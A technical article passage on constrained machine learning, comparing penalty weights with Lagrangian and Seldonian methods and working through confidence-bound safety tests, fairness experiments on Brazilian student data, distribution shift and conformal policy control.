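| Risky | 0 | 1 | λ |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.5λ |
| Safe | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A limit of 0.5 on harm rules out the risky model and selects the middle model, which has a lower loss than the safe model. No penalty weight λ selects the middle model, because it beats the risky model only when λ is above 1.2 and the safe model only when λ is below 0.8. As λ rises from zero, the choice switches directly from the risky model to the safe one at λ = 1.

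The middle model is still on the Pareto frontier, because neither of the others is better in both respects. A user looking for a good compromise by trying many values of λ would never find it.

The objection's defenders could get around this by mixing the two models. For each case, a system could toss a coin and apply the risky model on heads and the safe model on tails. Its average loss and average harm would both be 0.5, so it would meet the limit and beat the middle model. In general, mixing models makes the trade-off curve convex again. A penalty still cannot pick out this mixture, because all mixtures of the two models tie at λ = 1. Mixing may also be unacceptable because half of all patients would get their treatment from a model with twice the permitted harm, and because the system would have to toss the coin for every case. Tossing it once and keeping the result would carry a 50%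 chance of choosing the model that breaks the limit.

Fixed penalties still often work well in practice. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) offers an explanation. In some standard statistical problems, the multiplier shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so even a moderate penalty comes close to the constrained solution. The paper cautions that this reasoning may not apply to deep learning, where models can have far more parameters than there are observations. It also does not apply to the job applicants example, because the constraint there conflicts with the objective and the multiplier stays at 0.85 however much data the employer collects.

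### Penalising only the excess

So far the penalty has applied to all of the harm. Applying it only to the harm above the limit removes the problem with the three models. At a limit of 0.5, the risky model exceeds the limit by 0.5 and the others do not exceed it. The totals are then 0.5λ for the risky model, 0.6 for the middle model and 1 for the safe model, so the middle model has the lowest total for every λ above 1.2.

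Optimisation textbooks have long treated penalising the excess over a limit as a way to solve constrained problems, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt it from their criticism. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) explains that the result depends on the shape of the penalty. If the penalty grows in proportion to the excess, a large enough weight can give exactly the constrained solution. If it grows with the square of the excess, the solution generally becomes exact only as the weight goes to infinity.

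In the job applicant example, where the gap is limited to 0.1, a penalty proportional to the excess gives the right line at any weight of 0.85 or more. A squared penalty leaves a gap of 0.14 with a weight of 10 and 0.104 with a weight of 100. Squaring makes the penalty for a small excess almost zero, so some excess always remains.

The objection about disguise is therefore partly right. Some penalties do act as constraints, but they contain the threshold ε, so the user must still say how much harm is acceptable. λ only has to be large enough to enforce that limit.

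### Letting the algorithm adjust λ

An algorithm can also find λ itself while it trains the model. It works with the Lagrangian, which combines loss and constraint in one expression:

loss + λ × (harm − ε).

The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Descent: with λ fixed, change the model's parameters a little to lower the Lagrangian.
2. Ascent: measure the harm, and add (harm − ε) times a step size to λ. If λ falls below zero, set it to zero.

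While the model breaks the limit, λ rises and the next descent steps put more weight on reducing harm. When the model is within the limit, λ falls and the steps put relatively more weight on reducing the loss. A fixed penalty is the special case in which the ascent step size is zero, so λ never changes.

The job applicant example shows how this converges. The limit is 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the step size is 1 and the algorithm finds the best line for the current λ before each update.

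| Round | λ | Gap of best line | Added to λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| 2 | 0.567 | 0.289 | 0.189 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.163 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.819 | 0.121 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.840 | 0.107 | 0.007 |

The gap approaches 0.1 and λ approaches 0.85, the multiplier from the exact calculation. The user supplied only the limit and the step size. Ramirez and colleagues note that if λ never stops growing, often no model can satisfy the constraint.

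The same procedure fails with the risky, middle and safe models. When λ is below 1, the algorithm picks the risky model, whose harm of 1 pushes λ up. When λ is above 1, it picks the safe model, whose harm of 0 brings λ back down. It alternates between the two forever and never selects the middle model, because each descent step still minimises for a fixed λ.

One remedy is the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty on the violation. This can turn the solution the user wants into a local minimum that descent can reach. Another remedy, PI control, comes from engineering and sets λ using both the current excess and the running total of past ones. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien argue in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) that the two are equivalent. They trace the basic approach, descent and ascent on the Lagrangian, to work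 by Arrow and others in 1958, and describe it as a dominant method in constrained deep learning.

According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), however, people rarely use constrained algorithms to train networks, because constrained problems of that size are much harder to solve.

### The dispute over penalties in deep learning

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable, for three reasons: it may be unable to reach the right solution, its weight takes a lot of work to tune, and it lets people relax the requirement without anyone noticing.

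Their evidence for the first reason is a smooth version of the three-model problem. The loss is cos x and the harm is sin x, for x between 0 and π/2. Whatever the weight on harm, the penalised sum is lowest at one of the two ends, where either harm or loss is at its maximum. The example therefore counts against fixed penalties, but plain descent and ascent, the simplest alternative, did not converge. With PI control added, descent and ascent found the correct x at every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

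Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while keeping at most half of its weights active. They tuned the penalty's strength by repeatedly narrowing the range, and needed seven training runs to get within one percentage point of that limit. According to them, a constrained method can reach the target in a single run. The comparison goes back to *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, a 2022 paper by some of the same researchers, which replaced trial and error over penalties with a constraint on the number of active weights.

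This experiment is less persuasive than it looks. Ramirez and colleagues say that overshooting the limit reduces performance, but they report the same training accuracy, 99.97%, with 84.5% of the weights active and with 25.3%. The network with 25.3% active met the limit at the start of the search. Landing close to a limit matters only when staying further inside it reduces performance, and here it did not reduce training accuracy.

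A second tuning experiment is a better example because accuracy and the constraint conflict in it. The task was to sort 400 points into two classes while giving one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values from 0 to 100, using each as a penalty weight and as a step size for λ. No penalty weight came within a percentage point of the target. Weights up to 1 left the average at 54% or below, and weights of 2.15 or more raised it to about 75% or more. With descent and ascent, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target.

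Nearly all the successful runs ended with λ at about 1.83, between two of the weights on the list. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search might well have found a penalty that works, but they claim that the user would have had to find a narrow range of weights, whereas the step size could vary by a factor of tens of thousands. The constrained runs took about 5% longer than the penalised ones in this experiment and under 2% longer in the digits experiment.

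The third reason is accountability, and it doesn't depend on any experiment. Suppose a company requires a fairness gap of zero and enforces it with a penalty. Someone on the team lowers the penalty's weight, the gap grows a little, accuracy improves, and the company reports the accuracy. To colleagues this looks like routine tuning. With a constraint, that person would have to raise the limit above zero, and if someone publishes the limit, anyone could see the change and ask about it. This seems the strongest of the three reasons, because it would still apply if optimisation software improved.

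Ramirez and colleagues raise several objections to their own position. Fixed penalties fit into ordinary training software and often give acceptable results. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the fixes add new settings to tune. A model may also satisfy a constraint on the training data but violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply, correctly, that penalties have the same problem, but this doesn't solve it for either method.

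The nearest thing to a reply from other researchers is an experiment by Wiedemann and colleagues. They fitted a network to 100 noisy points under the constraint that the fitted curve must never slope downwards, and then checked the slope at 10,000 positions. They repeated this 100 times with each method:

| Method | Runs with no violation |
| --- | --- |
| Penalty on the excess | 2 |
| Plain Lagrangian | 2 |
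| Augmented Lagrangian | 73 |
| Neural slack variables (their own method) | 100 |
| Network that can only slope upwards | 100 |

Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the failures to a weakness that penalties and multipliers share. Neither has any effect where the curve already meets the constraint, so later training can move the curve back into violation before anything corrects it. Their own method trains a second network whose output always satisfies the constraint, and keeps pulling the curve towards that output. This prevented violations but made the model somewhat less accurate. The network that could only slope upwards also had no violations, and its errors were smaller.

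These results do not contradict Ramirez and colleagues' main argument. The penalty in the experiment applied only to the excess, a case they exempt, and its weight changed during training. The violations were also tiny. With the penalty, about 0.6% of positions sloped downwards, and only very slightly. But the plain Lagrangian did worse than the penalty on every measure of violation. Evidently, writing a requirement as a constraint does not ensure that training will satisfy it, and the specific training method can matter more than whether it uses a penalty or a multiplier.

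*CG4AI* (2026), a paper on another method of constrained training, cites a result by Elenter and colleagues showing that Lagrangian training can come close to satisfying the constraints and close to the best possible objective when a model has many more parameters than the task needs. Dents in the trade-off curve like the one that made λ fail in the three-model example may therefore matter less for such models. But coming close to satisfying a constraint still falls short of what a limit requires, and the paper also says that penalties cannot guarantee that a model will meet its constraints in use.

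### Neyman–Pearson classification

Statisticians separated objectives from constraints long before machine learning. In papers of 1928 and 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a way of testing hypotheses that treats two kinds of error unequally. A type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis, the one being tested, when it is true, and a type II error is failing to reject it when it is false. As *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes the method, the statistician considers only tests whose probability of a type I error is at most α, usually 0.05, and among those looks for one with a small probability of a type II error.

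The cap on type I errors has a drawback here too, because when the truth lies only just outside the null hypothesis, the probability of a type II error typically approaches 1 − α, or 95% when α is 5%. Statisticians therefore judge a test by how well it detects differences of at least some minimum size.

Neyman–Pearson classification applies the same split to models that sort cases into categories. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) contrasts ordinary classification, which minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the Neyman–Pearson approach, which minimises one error rate subject to a cap on the other. The paper gives spam filtering and machine monitoring as examples of tasks where avoiding one kind of error is essential.

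For example, suppose a scan gives each tumour a score. Within each class, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for benign tumours and 2 for malignant ones. One tumour in ten is malignant, and the model labels a tumour malignant if its score exceeds a cut-off.

| Rule for the cut-off | Malignant tumours missed | Benign tumours labelled malignant | All tumours mislabelled |
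| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest errors overall | 54% | 1.8% | 7% |
| At most 5% of malignant tumours missed | 5% | 36% | 33% |

The cut-off with the fewest errors misses more than half the cancers. The capped rule makes almost five times as many errors, but nearly all of them are false alarms, so a hospital might reasonably prefer it.

A weighted sum could produce the same cut-off if each missed cancer counted as much as about 33 false alarms. But that weight is right only when one tumour in ten is malignant. In a clinic where one in a hundred is malignant, the weight would have to be about 360. The 5% cap and the cut-off that satisfies it are the same in both clinics.

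This calculation assumes that the hospital knows how the scores are distributed. When it has only a sample, the 2011 paper concludes, it can at best keep the type I error below the cap with high probability. The paper requires a procedure that does so with a probability chosen in advance. In the Seldonian framework, this is a behavioural constraint with g(θ) = type I error − α and a δ that the user chooses. Thomas and colleagues' contribution was to let the user replace the type I error with many other measures of bad behaviour.

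Strictly enforcing the cap can raise the type II error, and more data may not fix this. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) describes a negative result about methods that choose whichever classifier does best on the sample. If such a method must keep the type I error below α with high probability, its type II error isn't guaranteed to approach the lowest value the cap allows, however large the sample. Some methods avoid this by letting the type I error exceed α slightly. Seldonian algorithms can't, because they must satisfy the constraint and only have to try to do well on the objective.

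## Enforcing the limit when only data are available

A sample can make a model look safer than it is, so any algorithm that returns models will sometimes return one that breaks the constraint. A Seldonian algorithm keeps the probability of this at or below δ.

### What the probability refers to

Thomas and colleagues treat a learning algorithm as a function, a, that takes a data set D and returns a solution a(D). The guarantee is

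Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

and the only random thing in it is D: the 1,000 hospitals in the earlier example differ only in their data. The designer's task is what Thomas and colleagues call a Seldonian optimisation problem:

find a* ∈ arg max f(a), subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every constraint i.

Finding the best algorithm is generally intractable, so Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints and merely tries to do well on f.

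A particular model is either safe or unsafe, with nothing random about it, so the simpler statement a user might prefer, "this model is safe with a probability of 95%", doesn't fit. In the job applicants example, the line with a slope of 0.95 has a gap of 0.1 between the groups, whatever data the employer collected. It therefore meets a limit of 0.2 with probability 1 and a limit of 0.05 with probability 0. Restricting an algorithm to models that are safe with a probability of 95% would require already knowing which models are safe.

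Alternatively, the algorithm could use the data to compute a 95% upper confidence bound on g for every model, keep the models whose bound is below zero, and return the most accurate of them. Thomas and colleagues reject this because it can fail almost every time. Suppose the employer considers 100 lines that all slightly exceed the limit, and each has a 5% chance of looking safe in the sample. If these chances are independent, at least one line looks safe in 99.4% of samples, and the algorithm then returns a line that exceeds the limit. In general, the probability of failure can be as high as δ times the number of models, up to 1. A Bayesian calculation, which starts from prior probabilities for what the population might be like, would avoid this problem, but its guarantee depends on the prior being right, which the user may be unable to check.

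### Choosing one candidate and testing it

The simplest solution is to test only one model, using data that played no part in choosing it. Thomas and colleagues' basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data into candidate data, D₁, and safety data, D₂.
2. Use D₁ to choose one model, the candidate solution.
3. Use D₂ to compute an upper bound on each gᵢ of the candidate. Each bound must be correct with a probability of at least 1 − δᵢ.
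4. If every bound is at most zero, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", or NSF.

The guarantee comes entirely from the last two steps, which make up the safety test. A candidate that breaks a constraint has a true g above zero, so it can pass only if the upper bound is below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds however the algorithm chose the candidate, as long as it did not use D₂ to choose it.

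The second step, candidate selection, determines how often the user gets a model and how good that model is. The algorithm should propose a line that will pass the safety test, so it predicts the test's result for each line it considers. The prediction combines the average and spread of the estimates from D₁ with the size of D₂. Researchers at UMass found these predictions too optimistic when the objective conflicts with a constraint, probably because the search overfits D₁. Their remedy, which they call a hack, is to double the margin when predicting the result.

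UMass' *Candidate Selection* turns this into a search that ordinary optimisation software can run. A line predicted to pass gets a score of minus its sample MSE. Any other line gets −100,000 minus the total amount by which its predicted bounds exceed zero. A line predicted to fail therefore never beats one predicted to pass, but the subtracted amount still guides the search towards lines that are closer to passing. The tutorial's practice problem limits the MSE to between 1.25 and 2.0. The search started from the ordinary least squares line and ended at a line with an intercept of 0.58 and a slope of 1.06, whose population MSE of about 1.34 is within the limits.

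There is no settled rule for dividing the data. A larger share of candidate data leads to a better choice but leaves less safety data, which widens the margin in the test. Thomas and colleagues put 20% of the data into D₁ and 80% into D₂ in their regression algorithms, whereas the toolkit's run of the practice problem used 40% and 60%.

### Two ways to set the margin

The upper bound on g is the average of the estimates from the m cases in D₂, plus a margin for sampling error. Thomas and colleagues use two formulas for the margin:

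| Method | Margin | Assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student's t | t × s/√m | Independent cases, and a normally distributed average |
| Hoeffding's inequality | b√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) | Independent cases, and estimates within a known range of width b |

Here s is the standard deviation of the estimates, and t is a number that depends on δ and, slightly, on m, and can be looked up in a standard table. For large samples, t is about 1.28 when δ is 0.1 and about 1.64 when δ is 0.05.

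Hoeffding's inequality holds for any shape of distribution, but it needs the range b. In the practice problem the noise is normal, so a squared error can be arbitrarily large, no finite b exists, and the inequality does not apply. Where it does apply, it usually gives a wide margin because it must hold even for the worst distribution within the range.

The t formula uses the spread in the data, so its margin is usually much narrower. It assumes that the average is normally distributed. By the central limit theorem, this is approximately true for an average of many independent cases, but rarely exactly true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. They defend these algorithms on the grounds that medical research uses the same methods even when the risks are high, and they ask designers to state the assumptions.

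The approximation can fail badly when the bad outcome is rare. The network discussed earlier must miss no more than 0.1% of malignant tumours, with a δ of 0.05. If it misses none of the 600 malignant tumours in the safety data, all the estimates are identical, so s and the margin are both zero and the network passes. But a network that misses 0.3% of malignant tumours, three times the limit, has a 16% chance of missing none out of 600. The real failure probability could therefore be more than three times δ.

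Hoeffding's inequality avoids this mistake, but certifying the network with it would take about 1.5 million malignant tumours, even if the network missed none. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes would take about 3,000. For a requirement like this one, the choice of bound matters more than any other part of the algorithm.

### One safety test in numbers

When Seldonian ML ran the practice problem with 1,000 points, it reserved 600 for the safety test, and the candidate's average squared error on them was about 1.612. The bounds that the software reported imply a standard deviation of about 2.23. With δ = 0.1, the margin is

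1.283 × 2.23/√600 ≈ 0.117.

The two upper bounds follow:

- For an MSE of at most 2.0: 1.612 − 2.0 + 0.117 = −0.271
- For an MSE of at least 1.25: 1.25 − 1.612 + 0.117 = −0.245

Both bounds are below zero, so the software returned the line. Its population MSE is about 1.71, which is within the margin. If the upper limit had been 1.65, the line would have met it only on the samples. The test would have rejected the line because the bound would have been 1.612 − 1.65 + 0.117 = 0.079, which is above zero.

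The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of points, so halving it takes four times as many points. With 2,400 reserved points, the margin would be about 0.058. With 60, it would be about 0.37, and the same average would narrowly pass the upper-limit test and narrowly fail the lower-limit test. The limits are 0.75 apart, so no line can pass both tests if the margin is above 0.375.

Lowering the failure probability δ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the margin 1.8 times as wide. Restoring the original width takes about 3.3 times as many data points, fewer than halving the margin would take at the same δ.

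In general, two constraints with a δ of 0.1 each are only guaranteed to hold together with a probability of at least 0.8. If the algorithm tests a single candidate, however, that probability is at least 0.9. A candidate that breaks either constraint is returned only if it passes the test for that constraint, which happens with a probability of at most 0.1, whatever happens in the other test. The same reasoning applies when Thomas and colleagues split a limit on the size of a gap into two constraints and give each a δ of 0.025. Each could have the full 0.05, which would reduce the data needed for a given margin by about 30%.

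### How much data the algorithms need

A single successful run shows little about how often an algorithm succeeds. UMass' *Plotting* therefore repeated the practice problem 1,000 times at each sample size, with sizes doubling from 32 to 65,536 points. It checked whether each returned line met the constraints by measuring the MSE on about 6.5 million fresh points. It compared the quasi-Seldonian algorithm with ordinary least squares, which often broke the lower limit.

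With very little data, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm returned no solution. As the data grew, its solutions moved from the middle of the permitted range towards the lower limit of 1.25, where the objective is best. It broke a constraint in at most 0.5% of trials, although δ allowed 10%. The rate is so low because the algorithm returns a line that breaks a constraint only if the line passes both candidate selection, which uses a doubled margin, and the safety test.

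The share of trials that returned a solution levelled off at around 80%. UMass leaves open whether the algorithm is consistent, meaning that with enough data it would almost always return a solution if one exists. A rough calculation suggests that it is not, at least in this problem. Let M be the margin in the safety test. With plenty of data, candidate selection picks a line whose MSE on the candidate data is about 1.25 + 2M, and the test requires an MSE of at least 1.25 + M on the safety data. The line therefore fails if its MSE is more than M lower on the safety data than on the candidate data. More data reduce M and the typical difference between the two MSEs at the same rate, so the chance of passing stays the same. That chance is about 79% if 40% of the data go to candidate selection.

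Tripling the margin in the prediction instead of doubling it would raise this to about 95% but slightly increase the MSE. Approaching 100% would require a multiplier that grows slowly with the amount of data.

Thomas and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the job applicants, with 200 trials at each sample size, a limit of 0.1 on the gap between the groups and a δ of 0.05. They compared a Seldonian algorithm based on Hoeffding's inequality with a quasi-Seldonian one based on Student's t. The Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution in more than half of the trials, and the t version needed about 10,000. The Hoeffding version never returned a line that broke the limit, and the t version returned one in fewer than 5% of trials. Both had a higher MSE than ordinary least squares, because narrowing the gap raises the MSE.

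These numbers roughly agree with the formulas. The algorithms pair applicants from the two groups, so 10,000 applicants provide about 4,000 pairs for the safety test. This makes the t margin about 0.04, well within the limit of 0.1. With 1,000 applicants the margin would be 0.13, so no line could pass. If aptitudes and predictions both lie between −3 and 3, a prediction error can vary over a range of 12, and Hoeffding's margin for 4,000 pairs is 0.26. Reducing that to 0.04 would take almost 40 times as many applicants.

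The Hoeffding guarantee is less strict here than it appears. Thomas and colleagues say that all values lie between −3 and 3, but they draw aptitudes from normal distributions that would put about 2% of group A above 3. Their pseudocode also uses the range of a single prediction error, but each estimate is the difference between two errors, so it can vary twice as widely. A strictly valid margin would be wider and require even more data.

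The same experiment also tested penalties with weights of 2, 4 and 8. A penalised regression always returns a line, so when data were scarce it often returned one with too large a gap, even with a weight that gave about the right gap on average.

### Comparison with other fair classifiers

Thomas and colleagues' third experiment used the records of the 43,303 Brazilian students. The task was to predict from nine entrance exams whether a student's average grade would be at least 3.0, while limiting unfairness between men and women. They ran it separately for five definitions of fairness, each with a δ of 0.05:

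| Definition | What it compares between men and women | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disparate impact | Ratio of the shares predicted to do well | At least 0.8 |
| Demographic parity | Difference in the shares predicted to do well | 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Difference in false negative rates | 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | Difference in false positive rates | 0.2 |
| Equalised odds | Both differences in error rates together | 0.35 |

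For each definition and sample size, they ran 250 trials, each time drawing a training set at random and testing the result on a larger set of other students. They compared their algorithms with several standard classifiers and with two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Fairlearn handles many definitions based on rates within groups. Fairness Constraints limits the statistical association between sex and the predictions as a stand-in for disparate impact.

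The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition and sample size. The standard classifiers usually broke it. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints each broke it under some definitions, and with small training sets they often did so even under the definitions they were built for. Keeping within the limit made the Seldonian algorithms less accurate when data were scarce, and they often returned no solution. With enough data, their accuracy was similar to that of the best alternatives.

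The comparison is somewhat uneven. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that neither rival method was designed for all five definitions, and they used the first public release of Fairlearn. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* later repeated the experiment with a newer version, with 50 trials per sample size and a limit of 0.2 for demographic parity. Fairlearn came close to its best accuracy with nearly any amount of data, but it still broke the constraints. At most sample sizes, it was very likely to break the one on disparate impact.

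Fairlearn also had to return a model in every trial, whereas a Seldonian algorithm that returned NSF counted as safe. A user could remove this difference by letting Fairlearn choose the candidate and then running a safety test on it. The combination would have the same guarantee as the other Seldonian algorithms, because the guarantee does not depend on how the candidate is chosen. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the safety test, but it does not show that Thomas and colleagues' way of choosing candidates is better than Fairlearn's.

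### Testing again on the same data

A user who gets NSF will be tempted to change the model or the search settings and test a new candidate on the same safety data. Each attempt gives a bad model another chance to pass. Thomas and colleagues note that after k runs, the probability of having returned a bad model can be as high as kδ, up to a maximum of 1. With a δ of 0.05, this bound reaches 1 after 20 attempts and no longer guarantees anything.

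Even kδ holds only if the user learns nothing from the safety data except that the earlier candidates failed. A user who sees from the bounds that a candidate failed narrowly for one group, and adjusts the next candidate accordingly, is using the safety data to select candidates. The new candidate may then fit the quirks of that sample, and its test no longer has a known failure probability.

The simplest remedy is to decide on the number of attempts in advance and divide δ among them. For ten attempts, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.005 per test, and each test needs only about 2.5 times as much data for the same margin. The user can also collect new safety data for every attempt, although the bound on the total risk over k attempts is still kδ.

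Thomas and colleagues suggest more sophisticated tools for future work, the reusable holdout and confidence sequences. The reusable holdout lets a user consult the same reserved data repeatedly while controlling how much each answer reveals. Confidence sequences are intervals that remain valid at all sample sizes at once, so a user could keep testing as new data arrive without exceeding δ overall.

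### When the answer is No Solution Found

NSF counts as safe under the guarantee. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), which presents a Seldonian classification algorithm called ELF, writes this as g(NSF) = 0. An algorithm that always returns NSF therefore satisfies every behavioural constraint but is useless, so the paper also requires ELF to be consistent and proves that it is.

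Counting NSF as a success also affects how users should read δ. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run an algorithm with a δ of 0.05, and no network can satisfy the constraint. Up to about 50 hospitals may get a network, and all of those networks will break the constraint. The guarantee holds because the other 950 or so get NSF. A hospital that gets a network therefore can't conclude that the network is safe with a probability of 95%. This matters most when the algorithm rarely returns a network, so a user should also know how often it returns one on similar problems.

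When the algorithm returns NSF, the user has to make the decision some other way. Thomas and colleagues have in mind cases where the algorithm is meant to improve on an existing system, so the user can simply keep that system. But the existing system may be the reason the user wanted a constraint. A university that gets NSF and goes back to ordinary regression keeps a gap of about 0.28 grade points between men and women, more than five times its limit of 0.05.

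Some applications have no system to fall back on but still need a decision, and Thomas and colleagues concede that their framework may not be viable there. For cases with too little data, they mention a weaker standard, under which the algorithm would return a model unless someone could use the same data to show with high confidence that the model breaks the constraint. This would protect the user from a charge of negligence, but it would offer little protection to the people affected, because violations are harder to show with less data.

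Thomas and colleagues list among their open questions how an algorithm could explain an NSF, for example by reporting whether the constraints seem to conflict or whether more data would help.

### When the population changes

The safety test covers the population the data came from. If the population changes after the test, the model's g can change even though the model stays the same. Suppose a network misses 2% of malignant tumours in younger patients and 10% in older ones, and the limit is 5%. If 20% of the patients with malignant tumours are older, the network misses 3.6% overall and meets the limit. If the share of older patients rises to 50%, it misses 6%.

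Giguere and colleagues addressed this kind of change in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022). They assume that the groups' proportions may change but people within each group stay the same. Their algorithms, called Shifty, need no data from the new population during training. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) explains that the user instead supplies the new proportions, exactly or as ranges. Shifty uses one part of the data to choose a candidate model and the other to compute an upper bound for the new population. It returns no model if the bound is too high.

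In the tumour example, a hospital that expects half its patients to be older could count each older patient in the safety data 2.5 times and each younger one 0.625 times. If it knows only that the share of older patients will be between 20% and 35%, it has to use the worst case, which is 35%. The network misses 4.8% at that share, so it could still pass, but only with enough data to make the margin very small.

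Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census data and on university entrance exams. They report that its models avoided unfair bias after a demographic shift, while existing methods did not. But Shifty makes a strong assumption, that only the proportions of the groups change. If a new scanner makes tumours harder to recognise in every age group, correcting the proportions won't help.

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) starts from a limit on how much the population can change and calculates how much a fairness violation can grow. One case it covers is label shift, where the share of qualified people in each group changes. Suppose a bank approves 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups. If the share of qualified applicants in a group changes by 10 percentage points, the group's approval rate changes by 6. The gap between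 the two groups' approval rates could grow by 12 points if the rates move in opposite directions. To stay within a limit of 15 points after such a shift, the bank would have to show that the gap is at most 3 points today.

That is often too cautious, as the paper says, because its bound ignores the direction of each group's change and so overstates how much the gap can grow when both groups move the same way. If the share of qualified applicants rises by 10 percentage points in both groups, the gap doesn't grow.

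Both approaches require the user to say in advance how the population might change. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether the safety test could use bounds that tolerate small, less specific changes. For changes nobody foresaw, the user has to keep collecting data and repeat the test, dividing δ among the repetitions.

### Guarantees that hold on average

A Seldonian guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns a model whose error exceeds the limit. Conformal methods usually limit the average loss instead. They use a reserved sample to set a threshold so that the guarantee holds for the next case, without assuming any particular distribution. The method in *Conformal Policy Control* keeps the expected loss at or below a level α, where the loss might be 1 if a medical chatbot makes a false claim and 0 otherwise. This expected loss is an average over both the next case and the random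 reserved sample.

The two kinds of guarantee allow different failures. Suppose many hospitals each obtain a network, and the limit on missed malignant tumours is 0.1%. If half the networks miss 0.2% and the other half miss none, the average is 0.1%, so the guarantee on the average holds. A Seldonian guarantee with a δ of 0.05 fails, because half the networks exceed the limit. Now suppose that 4% of the networks miss every tumour and the rest miss none. The Seldonian guarantee holds, but the average is 4%, 40 times the limit.

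A guarantee that the average miss rate is at most 0.1% also means that no more than a tenth of the networks can miss 1% or more. It also needs less data. In standard conformal risk control, the method that *Conformal Policy Control* extends, the allowance for a loss between 0 and 1 is about 1/(m + 1). With 600 cases that is less than 0.002, compared with a Hoeffding margin of 0.05 at a δ of 0.05. The average may be enough for an organisation whose harms add up over many separate uses, but a hospital that will use one network for years has more reason to want the Seldonian guarantee.

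*Conformal Policy Control* also does something that the safety test can't. A user who has bought a finished model can treat it as the candidate and test it, but the test can only accept or reject it. The conformal method can pull the model part of the way back towards a policy that is already known to be safe:

1. The user runs the safe policy and records its actions and losses.
2. The method reweights these records to estimate the loss of a new policy. If the safe policy takes an action in 10% of cases and the new one would take it in 30%, each record of that action counts three times.
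3. It sets a cap on this ratio. A low cap keeps the system close to the safe policy, and a high cap lets it act almost like the optimised one. The method starts from the safe end and raises the cap only while every setting so far has kept the estimated loss, plus an allowance, within α.
4. In use, the system draws possible actions and rejects some of them, so that the actions it takes follow the capped policy.

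Starting from the safe end guards against a version of the 100-lines problem. A method that picks the most ambitious policy with an acceptable estimated loss tends to pick one whose true loss is higher than the estimate. Standard conformal risk control starts from the ambitious end and stops at the first acceptable setting, which works if the loss can only fall as the settings get safer. In a test on artificial losses without this property, the standard method exceeded the permitted risk and the new one did not.

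The method needs no access to the optimised model's training, and the user can change α without retraining anything. But it needs a safe policy to start from and assumes that the environment stays the same. It can't be used to allow actions that the safe policy never takes, because there are no records of their consequences. When the researchers used the method to search for biological molecules, a moderate limit on risk improved the results because the search wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible designs.

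## Choosing the threshold

The safety test compares a model's behaviour with a threshold, ε, that the data do not determine. A university can estimate how much a model's errors differ between men and women, but it has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. People usually base the number on the units of the outcome, law or custom, the present system's performance, a regulator's requirement, or an estimate of the harm each error does.

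### A limit in grade points

A threshold is easiest to judge in units that people already use. Thomas and colleagues ran a regression experiment with the Brazilian students, whose grades run from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. They limited the gap between men and women to 0.05 grade points, with a δ of 0.05. They trained each method on all students but one, predicted the remaining student's grade, and repeated this for every student.

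| Method | Gap between men and women |
| --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Linear regression with a penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Linear regression with a penalty, weight 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with a penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with a penalty, weight 1.0 | 0.01 |

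The three standard methods put women at a disadvantage of more than a quarter of a grade point. All three quasi-Seldonian versions stayed within the limit, though their mean squared error was slightly higher. Thomas and colleagues warn against reading the results as better predictions for everyone.

The penalty with a weight of 1.0 also brought the gap below 0.05, but Thomas and colleagues conclude from the standard errors that the gap would still exceed the limit more than 5% of the time. A weight of 0.1 hardly reduced the gap.

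The quasi-Seldonian algorithms returned a solution in all 43,303 runs, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two of the training sets have all but one student in common. In effect, Thomas and colleagues ran each method on a single data set. Their classification experiment drew a new training set for every trial, so it is better evidence that the failure rate stays below δ.

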